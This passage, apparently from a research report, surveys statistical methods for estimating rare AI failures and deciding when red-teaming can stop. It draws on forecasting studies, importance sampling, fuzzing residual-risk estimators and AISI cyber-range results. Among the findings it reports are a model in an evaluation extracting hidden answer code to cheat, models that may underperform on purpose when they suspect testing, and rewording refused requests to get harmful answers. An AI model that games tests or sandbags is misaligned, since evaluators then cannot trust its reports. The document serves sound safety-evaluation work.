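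The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but the average chance of getting all 16 right was 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind it on single answers and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

These scores would be lower if mistakes were equally likely on every question. Gemini 4 Neon got 96.8% of single answers right, so with evenly spread mistakes it would get all 16 right about 59% of the time (0.968^16). The actual figure was 85.8%, because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right, where a single try can easily miss the mistakes.

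Slight changes to a question also affected how often models failed. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions produced 11 wrong answers in total. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the failure rates don't apply to everyday use. The test does show how many failures a single try can miss, even in the strongest public models.

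### Forecasting the riskiest query

In a large deployment, much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues forecast how high the highest will be among n deployment queries, using a much smaller test set:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Rank the scores and estimate how rare each of the ten highest is. In a test of 1,000 queries, for example, about one query in 100 reaches the tenth-highest score.
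4. Plot the logarithm of that rarity against the score and fit a straight line to the ten points.
5. Extend the line to the score that one query in n would reach, and convert it back into a probability.

The score runs from minus infinity to plus infinity as p goes from 0 to 1, so extending the line cannot give a probability above 1.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 reaches 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries:

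| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly not have shown the behaviour. But based on the measured probabilities, at least one of a million queries may produce it fairly often.

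Extreme value theory, the study of the largest of many random values, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the rescaled maximum of many independent draws can approach only three families of distributions. In one, the Gumbel family, the share of values above x shrinks roughly exponentially as x grows, so its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line.

The theorem doesn't determine which family elicitation scores belong to. Jones and colleagues suggest the Gumbel family by analogy with training, where a model's error falls regularly as developers use more computation. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern, but this is at best a plausible hunch. Even if they are right about the family, a straight line isn't guaranteed at practical sample sizes. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*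 (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) notes that the maxima of a normal distribution also approach the Gumbel family, even though the logarithm of the normal distribution's tail is curved.

The case for the method therefore rests mainly on how well it predicts. Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each query, they computed the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed sentence of harmful information. This computation takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, a method they call the log-normal baseline.

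The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, and underestimates are the more dangerous error. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. To produce that average, the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000.

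They also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability would exceed a threshold such as 50%, using test sets too small to be likely to contain one. The average error was a factor of about 6, compared with more than 4,000 for the baseline. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets reduced the error to a factor of about 2.4, so much of the error came from which queries happened to be in a given test set. A developer normally has only one test set, but can split or resample it to see how much the forecast changes.

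A third forecast concerns the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if no query is risky by itself. For 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance is 63%. With 1,000 test queries, this forecast was off by an average factor of about 20.

A model can give the same information in many ways besides one fixed sentence. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the answer. Their forecasts for the riskiest query were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average, probably in part because the probabilities were much higher and left less room for error. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

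None of these forecasts went beyond a thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues think their method could extend to billions of queries, because the line would be only a little longer on a logarithmic plot. But on that plot, the distance from 1,000 queries to a billion is three times the distance from 1,000 to 100,000.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer answers

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to a single query. Importance sampling can reduce this number. The tester draws answers from a variant of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the variant. The average weight over all answers, counting harmless ones as zero, estimates the original model's rate.

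Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the variant once in five. Of 500 answers from the variant, about 100 will be harmful. If each of those is 2,000 times as likely under the variant as under the original, each has a weight of 1/2,000. Adding the 100 weights and dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000, the correct rate for the original. If the 500 answers came from the original instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

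In practice the weights vary from answer to answer. If some harmful answers are much more likely under the original than under the variant, a few large weights dominate the average and make it unreliable. The variant must also be able to produce every harmful answer the original can. The best variant therefore stays close to the original and differs mainly in how often it produces harmful answers.

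Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for hallucination and for sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and it saved more answers when the behaviour was rarer. But the comparison left out queries for which 10,000 direct samples had found no instance of the behaviour, which are the ones where a developer would need the method most. One published estimate is about five in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of direct sampling.

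This version of importance sampling requires access to the model's weights. The method of Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only prompts and answers. They search for prompts that lead to extremely long or repetitive answers, raising the required severity in stages. They estimate the chance that a prompt reaches the first level of severity, then the chance that prompts which reached it also reach the next, and multiply these chances. Six stages with a one-in-ten chance each would give a rate of one in a million. They measured rare behaviour this way using as few as 200 evaluations.

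Better estimates for individual queries could also improve forecasts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which presents another estimator, proposes feeding its results into the forecast by Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast of their own. If a share F of test queries have an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

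1 − F^n

For example, if one test query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, F is 0.999, and the chance for 1,000 new queries is 63%.

They tested this on 309 of the requests, each reworded 25 ways, using 30% of the 7,725 wordings as the test set and the rest as the deployment. The forecasts were close to the results. However, they split the wordings at random, so almost every request had some wordings in the test set, and the experiment mainly shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests. The formula also can't forecast risks above that of the riskiest test query. F is 1 above that level, so the forecast risk is zero however many queries the model receives. Forecasting beyond it requires an assumption about the tail, such as that it follows a straight line.

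### When the highest scores are missing from the sample

Schwarzer and Niekum imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would most likely include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from real users would include about a hundred. If these prompts are unlike the rest, the scores of the other prompts contain no information about them, so changing how the line is fitted cannot help.

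In a small constructed version of this problem, users try to get a model to reveal a secret password. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test set contains none, the forecast reflects only the ordinary prompts and is too low.

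The forecast also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the riskiest prompt in a deployment of 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

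Jones and colleagues had found the opposite tendency, with about two-thirds of their forecasts too high. Schwarzer and Niekum explain how this can happen. The method assumes that about one query in 1,000 would reach the highest score among 1,000 queries, but on average (on a logarithmic scale) that score is nearly twice as rare. This makes the line too steep, which raises the forecast. A tail that bends upwards, or a rare kind of prompt missing from the test set, lowers it. With the toxic prompts the downward effect was larger, so a developer can't rely on the forecast being too high rather than too low.

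Their remedy is to change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, measured how far the forecast missed, and trained the model to reduce that error. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. The training also needs scores for many prompts of the kinds the model will receive in deployment, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of prompt that nobody has collected.

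### When use differs from the test

A model's rate of harmful output depends on the mix of prompts. Eshra and colleagues generated their prompts artificially and found that the same model had very different rates under different prompt distributions. They warn against reading any of these rates as estimates for real use. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, so their results don't show what happens when users ask for other things.

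The replay method of Williams and colleagues is a more realistic check, because they could compare rates predicted from earlier conversations with rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, the browser misuse described earlier. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. With an error of that size, a limit of 3 per 100,000 from clean simulated conversations would have to rise to 63.

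The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently, and little from changes in what users asked for. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for ordinary chat, but the data did not include business customers, programming tools or conversations with attached files.

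Simulation was also no better overall than assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Simulation had the smaller error for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least half. Simulation is probably most useful to a developer when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is hard to know in advance.

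### When the judge misses harmful answers

A clean record also depends on how well the judge, whether a person or a program, catches harmful answers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study with no adverse events to ask how thorough the search for them was. If a judge catches only a share s of harmful answers, the rule of three becomes 3/(s × n). If it catches half of them, 1,000 clean trials give an upper limit of 0.6%.

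Automatic scoring can miss many harmful outputs. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum measured only whether the reply began with the password. When they sampled 8,064 longer replies from an untrained model, 388 contained the password. In 170 of those (44%), it appeared only later in the reply, so checking just the first word would have missed them.

As with rare theorems, a judge's false alarms matter more when the behaviour is rarer, but people can find and remove them by rereading the flagged answers. Harmful answers that the judge missed are harder to find because they are among the many it passed.

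### When users keep trying

All these calculations treat queries as independent draws, but a user who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again. For 100 of their requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the one of 25 rewordings with the highest estimated rate of harmful answers. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. The rewordings were ordinary paraphrases, and a determined attacker would also learn from each refusal.

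## Judging when a red-teaming campaign can stop

Red-teamers must at some point decide that they have searched enough. Software testers have studied this decision longest, because a fuzzer, which feeds generated inputs to a program, can run forever. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme set neither a minimum amount of fuzzing nor a maximum acceptable risk, so individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

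### Residual risk in fuzzing

*STADS*, Böhme's framework for estimating what a fuzzer has missed, treats each input as a case and the path it takes through the code as its kind. Residual risk is the probability that the next input exposes a bug when none has so far. To bound it, Böhme counts a path that ends in a crash as a different kind from the same path without a crash. If nothing has crashed, all the crashing kinds are still undiscovered, so the chance of a crash can't exceed the missing mass, which f1/n estimates.

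In the week-long run on the image library, this estimate put the residual risk at no more than about one in 142,000 after 12 hours and one in 1.3 million after 24. The time since the last discovery is a much worse guide. At 24 hours, the fuzzer had found its latest path only 31 seconds earlier, but the estimate implied that the next would take about 15 minutes.

For independent inputs, the rule of three puts the upper bound even lower, at one in 21 million after 12 hours. But that bound falls with every clean input, whether or not the fuzzer is still reaching untested code. The path count shows whether it is, which matters when the fuzzer changes its search as it runs.

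Böhme tested the framework on six programs, with ten 100-hour runs of an adaptive fuzzer on each. Dividing the average number of paths found after six hours by the average estimated share gives the approximate Chao1 total at that point:

| Program | Paths found after 6 hours | Estimated total at 6 hours | Paths found after 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 | 2,650 | 2,665 |
| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 | 2,340 | 2,623 |
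| openssl | 1,041 | 1,210 | 1,444 |
| libxml2 | 5,071 | 8,850 | 7,656 |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 | 3,370 | 2,568 |
| wireshark | 427 | 436 | 456 |

Four programs had passed their estimated totals by 100 hours. Libxml2 passed its total later, reaching 10,846 paths after 800 hours. Chao1 is a lower bound, so some underestimation is expected. Böhme measured the error of Chao1 against its own estimate at 100 hours, which makes the method look more accurate than it was for programs that were still yielding new paths.

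The residual-risk estimates from the ten runs on a program agreed to within a factor of ten, so one run is fairly representative of the others. All ten estimates could still be wrong in the same direction.

### Which attackers the estimate covers

Böhme limits the guarantee to attackers whose resources and fuzzer efficiency are similar to the tester's or lower. The guarantee also covers only bugs that the fuzzer can reach and the tester's tools can recognise. For example, a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never trigger a bug that depends on one.

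Even against an equal attacker the guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because f1/n is the risk of a single input and an attacker makes many. Suppose each independent try has the same chance of triggering a particular failure, whether a tester or an attacker makes it. The chance that the testers miss the failure and the attacker then finds it is highest when the failure is rare enough to miss but common enough to find later:

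| Attacker's tries compared with the testers' | Highest chance that the testers miss the failure and the attacker finds it |
|---|---|
| One-hundredth | 0.4% |
| One-tenth | 3.5% |
| The same number | 25% |
| Ten times as many | 72% |
| A hundred times as many | 95% |

These figures are for a single failure. An attacker is more likely to find one if several remain undiscovered. For a widely used model, attackers together could easily make a hundred times as many attempts as the testers.

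### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

A blackbox fuzzer generates inputs without using the program's response. A greybox fuzzer saves each input that reaches new code and alters it to make later inputs. Liyanage (2021), in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing*, explains that each saved input changes the distribution from which the next ones come. The chance of finding a particular bug therefore rises during the campaign, but f1/n still includes all the earlier inputs, for which that chance was lower.

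Some file formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, and a program may reject any file without it. Once the fuzzer produces that sequence, it can test a large part of the program that it couldn't reach before. In one of Böhme's runs on libjpeg-turbo, the number of paths found rose from about 2,000 to 2,500 after discovery had seemed to level off.

In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches the permitted risk might stop orders of magnitude too early. They also argue that nobody can directly estimate the chance of a bug in such a campaign, and that testers should use the chance of reaching new code as an upper bound.

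They proposed two kinds of correction. A reset estimator counts singletons only from the most recent part of the campaign. A mean local estimator makes a separate estimate for each saved input and averages these estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input. Lee and Böhme (2025) later tested both in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, using 24-hour greybox campaigns on eight programs. The reset estimate was at least 100 times too low for every program, and about 2,600 times too low on average. The mean local estimate was about 70 times too high on average, and an improved version about 33 times too high. Overestimates are safer, but errors this large could keep a tester going long after the real risk had fallen below the threshold.

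Testers can also look at how the rate of discovery changes over time. Liyanage reports that the chance of reaching new code fell roughly as a power of the number of inputs. Straight lines fitted on logarithmic scales to 10,000 of a billion inputs explained over 97% of the variation for most programs. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) consider a simpler policy of stopping when discovery drops below a fixed rate, such as 10 new branches of code per 15 minutes, and study how well testers can predict the discovery rate.

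Estimating how much code remains to be reached is harder. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, point out that analysing the source code gives an upper limit on what a fuzzer can reach, but no method can decide in general whether a given piece of code is reachable. Species estimators, which *STADS* suggested for this purpose, don't need that analysis, but they have tended to underestimate the reachable total. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to check how reliable they are.

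### Sessions that contain several new kinds

With blackbox fuzzing, the error can go the other way, because one input usually runs many pieces of code. Lee and Böhme imagine a program with a large, rarely visited part. The hundredth input enters it and runs more than a thousand pieces of code for the first time, which raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate is then about 10 new pieces of code per input, which is a poor guide to the chance that the next input finds anything new.

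They instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton. Three of the first 100 do, so the estimated chance is 3%. Ma and Chao devised this approach for Chinese poetry, where several rare characters often appear in the same line.

A long AI session can reveal several new kinds of failure, so the expected number of new kinds in the next session can be higher than the chance of finding any. If 400 coding-agent sessions contain 24 singletons (kinds of failure seen in only one session), the next session should reveal 24/400, or 0.06, new kinds on average. If those 24 singletons all come from 15 sessions, the estimated chance that the next session reveals any new kind is 15/400, or 3.75%.

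In Lee and Böhme's blackbox tests, the new estimator typically reached a chosen risk threshold 17% later than necessary, compared with 127% for Good–Turing. For the database program Sqlite3, the chance of reaching new code fell to one in 10,000 after about five and a half hours. The new estimator's estimate reached that level 20 minutes later, while Good–Turing's did not reach it within 24 hours in any of 20 runs.

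Most new code contains no bug, though. In four programs with known bugs, the new estimate was still roughly 40 to 350 times the actual chance of finding a bug.

### What changes with language models

Red-teamers can't trace a language model's answers through readable code, so they have to count kinds of failure directly. Few published studies apply species estimates to AI testing. Li, Hays and colleagues did so, but they analysed recorded coding-agent sessions, not a campaign in which people followed up their own discoveries.

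Human red-teamers can make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose the testers in the invented sample follow up each of their 24 singletons with ten variations that all produce the same failure. They now have 1,240 failures and no singletons, so the estimated missing mass is zero, although they have found no new kinds of failure. If instead their employer rewards only new kinds and they record each of the 60 kinds once, every kind is a singleton and the estimate is 100%. Recording repeats prevents this overestimate, but it doesn't prevent the underestimate caused by follow-up variations.

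Standard estimators can handle a failure that appears on only some tries, as long as its probability doesn't change between tests. Böhme distinguishes this case from programs whose earlier runs affect later ones, and for those he recommends restoring exactly the same state before every test. For a language model, this means starting a new conversation with its memory cleared and its files and tools reset.

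Böhme also suggests a turning-point test to check whether results are independent. If the share of successful attempts varies randomly from day to day, it should be higher than on both neighbouring days, or lower than on both, about two-thirds of the time. In a 32-day campaign, that is about 20 of the 30 days that have two neighbours. A much smaller number suggests a trend, such as red-teamers getting better at finding failures.

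AI auditors can repeat a search from scratch, so it is easy to produce two lists of findings and estimate the total from their overlap. But two runs of the same model probably share blind spots, which would make the estimate too low. Using different models helps only if their blind spots differ, and most of the models in *Humanity's First Exam* failed the same variant of a spatial question.

### Counting a whole campaign as one draw

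Adaptive search is much less of a problem if each campaign counts as a single observation. Searchers can then follow up whatever they like within a campaign, as long as the campaigns are independent of one another and have the same budget.

Suppose ten red teams each spend a week on the same model without sharing notes, and three of them each find a kind of failure that none of the other nine teams found. The estimated chance that another such team would find something new is then 3/10, or 30%. This is Lee and Böhme's count applied to campaigns instead of inputs. It is also closer to what a developer wants to know about attackers, because it estimates the chance that a whole attempt succeeds.

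Ten teams give only a rough estimate of the chance that the next team will find a new failure. To get a firmer upper limit on that chance, the developer can freeze the list of known failures and then bring in new teams. If ten new teams find nothing outside the list, the 95% upper limit is still 26%. Lowering it to 5% would take 59 new teams, all finding nothing outside the list.

Most developers could not hire 59 teams, but they could run an AI auditor 59 times. The result would apply only to that auditor with that budget. If many of its runs contain a singleton, a failure that no other run found, the estimated chance of another discovery will stay high.

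### Dividing effort among search methods

Missing-mass estimates can also show where to search next. *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2013) studies this problem for electricity grids, where operators may have only tens of minutes to find dangerous combinations of events among more than 100,000 possibilities. Several methods can suggest events to simulate, and the operators must choose which method to use each time.

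Their algorithm, Good-UCB, gives each method a score and uses the one with the highest:

f1/n + c × √(ln(4t)/n)

Here n is the number of tries with that method, t is the total number of tries with all methods, and f1 is the number of kinds that this method found once and no other method found. The second term is a bonus for methods with few tries, whose estimates are less certain, and c sets its size.

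Suppose testers have used three collections of prompts, with c = 0.1:

| Prompts | Tries | Singletons | Estimated missing mass | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 1.2 points | 2.2 |
| Medical advice | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Translation | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 2.9 | 4.9 |

The algorithm picks translation, although medical advice has the higher estimate. If the next seven translation prompts reveal no failures, it switches to medical advice.

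Bubeck and colleagues prove a limit on how many fewer kinds Good-UCB finds, on average, than an ideal searcher who always knows which method has the highest missing mass. With three methods, this limit is larger than the number of tries until there have been about 16,000, so it guarantees nothing in a small campaign. The proof also uses a c of about 4.2. In the example, that would make the bonuses 49 to 120 points, and the algorithm would mostly pick whichever collection had the fewest tries.

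When the methods differ, the best allocation can take far fewer tries than an equal one. In an idealised case with many equally likely kinds, suppose the three methods start with missing masses of 10%, 1% and 1%, and the target is 0.5% for each. Dividing the tries equally then takes about twice as many as the best allocation.

The theory assumes that different methods find different items. If they overlap, choosing the method most likely to find something new can be a mistake. Bubeck and colleagues give an example with two tries and three methods. The first method always finds item 1. The second finds item 1 or item 2, with a 40% chance of each, and the third does the same with items 1 and 3. Starting with the first method gives 1.4 items on average, but using the second and third gives 1.44. The loss is small, and their algorithm also did well in experiments with overlapping methods.

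The algorithm requires each method to draw independently from a fixed distribution. It therefore suits collections of prompts better than human teams, who change their approach as they learn. It also does not account for how severe a failure is, so a developer may want to reserve some tries for areas where a failure would do the most harm.

### A procedure for stopping

A developer could combine these methods as follows:

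1. Set the threshold before testing starts. It could be that at most one conversation in 1,000 shows a kind of failure that isn't on the list. Write down the model version, instructions, tools, judge and sorting rule too.
2. Run a random arm. Draw prompts at random from expected use, start each conversation afresh and record every failure, including repeats. Do not change the prompts because of what they reveal.
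3. Run an adaptive arm beside it. Give separate teams or AI auditors equal budgets, and keep their notes apart until they finish. Add their discoveries to the list of known kinds, but keep their cases out of the random arm's counts.
4. At dates fixed in advance, divide the number of random conversations that contain a singleton by the total number of random conversations. Once the result is below the threshold, freeze the list and draw a fresh random batch.
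5. Stop the random arm if the fresh batch passes. With 3,000 conversations and no new kind of failure, the 95% upper limit is one in 1,000.
6. If the batch fails, add the new kinds to the list, keep testing and later draw another batch.
7. Restart all the counts after a patch or a change of model. Old prompts can still show whether a repair worked, but they say nothing about how often new failures occur.

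The fresh batch is needed because the estimate will sometimes dip below the threshold too early by chance. It also gives a much tighter limit than the general guarantee for Good–Turing. Once the list is frozen, each new conversation either shows an unlisted kind or doesn't, so the calculation is the same as for a single named behaviour.

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* demonstrates such a check with simulated cipher keys. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next message would use a new key was 40.1%. The estimate needed only those 2,000 messages. Checking it took another 1,000, of which 41.2% used a key that wasn't among those already seen.

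A batch of 3,000 conversations has a 45% chance of failing even if the true rate of unlisted kinds of failure is one in 5,000, well below the threshold. With 6,300 conversations, the developer can allow up to two new kinds of failure and keep the same limit, which lowers the chance of failing to about 13%. Repeated attempts make it easier to pass by luck, so a developer who plans up to five could keep the overall risk of a wrong pass at 5% by requiring about 4,600 conversations with no new kind of failure in each attempt.

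A pass would support a claim about one version of the model, in conversations like those in the sample, for failures that the judge can recognise and the sorter can tell apart. It would not show how much harm a single failure could cause. It would also be consistent with up to 1,000 failures of unlisted kinds in a million conversations.

The random arm can't show how a determined attacker would fare. In Lee and Böhme's tests on the program libpcap, a blackbox input had on average about one chance in 36 million of reaching new code, compared with about one in 50 for the greybox fuzzer. Part of that gap may come from how they calculated the averages, but a low discovery rate in a random search can simply mean that random inputs rarely get past the first obstacle.

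To estimate the risk from attackers, the developer has to rely on the adaptive arm, which only limits the chance that the next team succeeds. If ten new teams have found nothing, the next could still have a 26% chance of success. If 20 independent attackers each had that chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

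## Asking about dangerous capabilities that no test covers

If ten new red teams find nothing, that is some evidence about what an eleventh similar team would find, but much weaker evidence about whether the model has dangerous capabilities that nobody has thought to test. Species estimators require cases drawn at random from one fixed population, which capability tests rarely provide.

### No list to draw from

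The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in domains including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. Suppose an evaluator writes 500 tasks in those three domains and a model succeeds at 200. She sorts the successes by the ability each required. Every ability appears at least twice, so there are no singletons and f1/n is zero.

That estimate may well be accurate for the next task she writes in the same domains. But it provides no evidence about a fourth domain, such as manipulating people, because she was never going to write tasks in that domain.

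Statisticians draw a sample from a list or source called the sampling frame. Corbet's frame was whatever might fly into his traps, and testers who sample user prompts have the prompt log. Nobody has such a list of capabilities, and it isn't clear what probability each one should have. If we weight capabilities by how often users request them, guidance on making a nerve agent gets almost no weight, because hardly anyone asks for it. Weighting them by their value to an attacker would be more relevant, but nobody knows those weights.

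Testers could instead ask a sample of experts to list the capabilities that worry them. If 40 experts do this independently, and six of the lists contain an item that no other list has, the chance that another expert's list would add something new is about 6/40, or 15%. This estimate covers only capabilities that similar experts would think of, and experts who read the same papers probably overlook the same ones.

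### One capability or several

Testers can count two failures as one kind if a single fix would remove both, but capabilities have no equally natural unit. AISI built a simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. A tester could count the attack as one capability, as 32, or as a few skills such as stealing passwords and moving between machines.

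Combinations of abilities make the counting harder. Testers who sort abilities into 25 categories can check each one and still miss a dangerous combination. Those categories form 300 pairs and 2,300 triples, and a real attack may depend on one particular triple.

Long chains of steps can also make a capability appear suddenly. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each of 32 steps, and one failure ends the attack:

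| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

The figures are only a rough guide, because real agents can retry a failed step. Still, a tester who records only complete attacks could see almost no successes from a model that has a 90% chance of completing each step, and frequent successes from one that has a 99% chance.

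### What a failed attempt shows

A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may not have elicited it, just as a model can store a fact without recalling it when asked. Spangher and colleagues give an example of how much a score can depend on elicitation. They raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA by changing only the prompt. With GEPA, a program that improves prompts by trial and error, the score was 0.40 after 600 calls to the model, 0.53 after 2,400 and 0.57 after 16,700. Their own search method reached 0.64 with about as many calls.

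Luck also affected the scores. Two other GEPA runs with 16,700 calls ended at 0.41 and 0.40. A tester who had made only one of those runs would have had little reason to suspect that the same model could score 0.64.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the software skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. If evaluators mark such a run as a failure, their score omits the model's demonstrated ability to find and exploit weaknesses in a test environment.

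A model that suspects it is being tested may also deliberately underperform. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, so evaluators may find this underperformance increasingly hard to notice.

### From no successes to success in every run

A result from December 2026 shows how quickly a record of no successful attacks can become outdated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra compromised it in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

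Ten failures in ten independent attempts would have put GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate below 26% with 95% confidence. Eleven successes in 11 runs put GPT-6 Astra's rate above 76%. These limits are consistent because each applies to one model in one setup. No estimator could have derived a limit for the newer model from the older model's failures. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

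Other tests showed that GPT-5.6 Sol had part of the ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a full attack workflow. That improvement is large but much less abrupt than going from no successes to success in every run.

The successes don't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

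Time limits also affect the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a five-hour limit would have turned all 12 successes into failures. GPT-6 Astra's median time was 42.6 hours, so most of its runs would have failed under a 40-hour limit. Anyone reporting zero successes should therefore state how much time and money each attempt was allowed.

Partial progress is probably the closest thing to a near miss in this kind of testing. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. It finished 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. If all ten had failed after 18 steps, the success rate would have been zero, but the evaluators would have had good reason to worry about the next model.

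They might not have had to wait for a new model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint, a version of the same model saved at another point in its training, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, although the difference between 3 and 6 could be chance. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

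### When the unseen part holds the worst harm

We may learn little about the danger even from a correct estimate of the missing mass, because it measures how often unseen kinds of failure occur, not how much harm they do. Suppose the missing mass is 1%, and a failure costs $100 on average if it is of a known kind and $100,000 if it is of an unseen kind. Out of 1,000 failures, we would expect 990 to be of known kinds and cost $99,000 in total. The other ten would cost $1 million, or 91% of the expected harm.

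| Average harm of an unseen failure, compared with a known one | Unseen share of expected harm if the missing mass is 1% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9% | 1% |
| 100 times | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 50% |
| 10,000 times | 99% | 91% |

More testing lowers these shares slowly. If failures follow the power law fitted to the invented sample, with α = 0.4, cutting the missing mass from 1% to 0.1% requires observing about 46 times as many failures. In the $100,000 example, unseen kinds of failure would still account for half of the expected harm.

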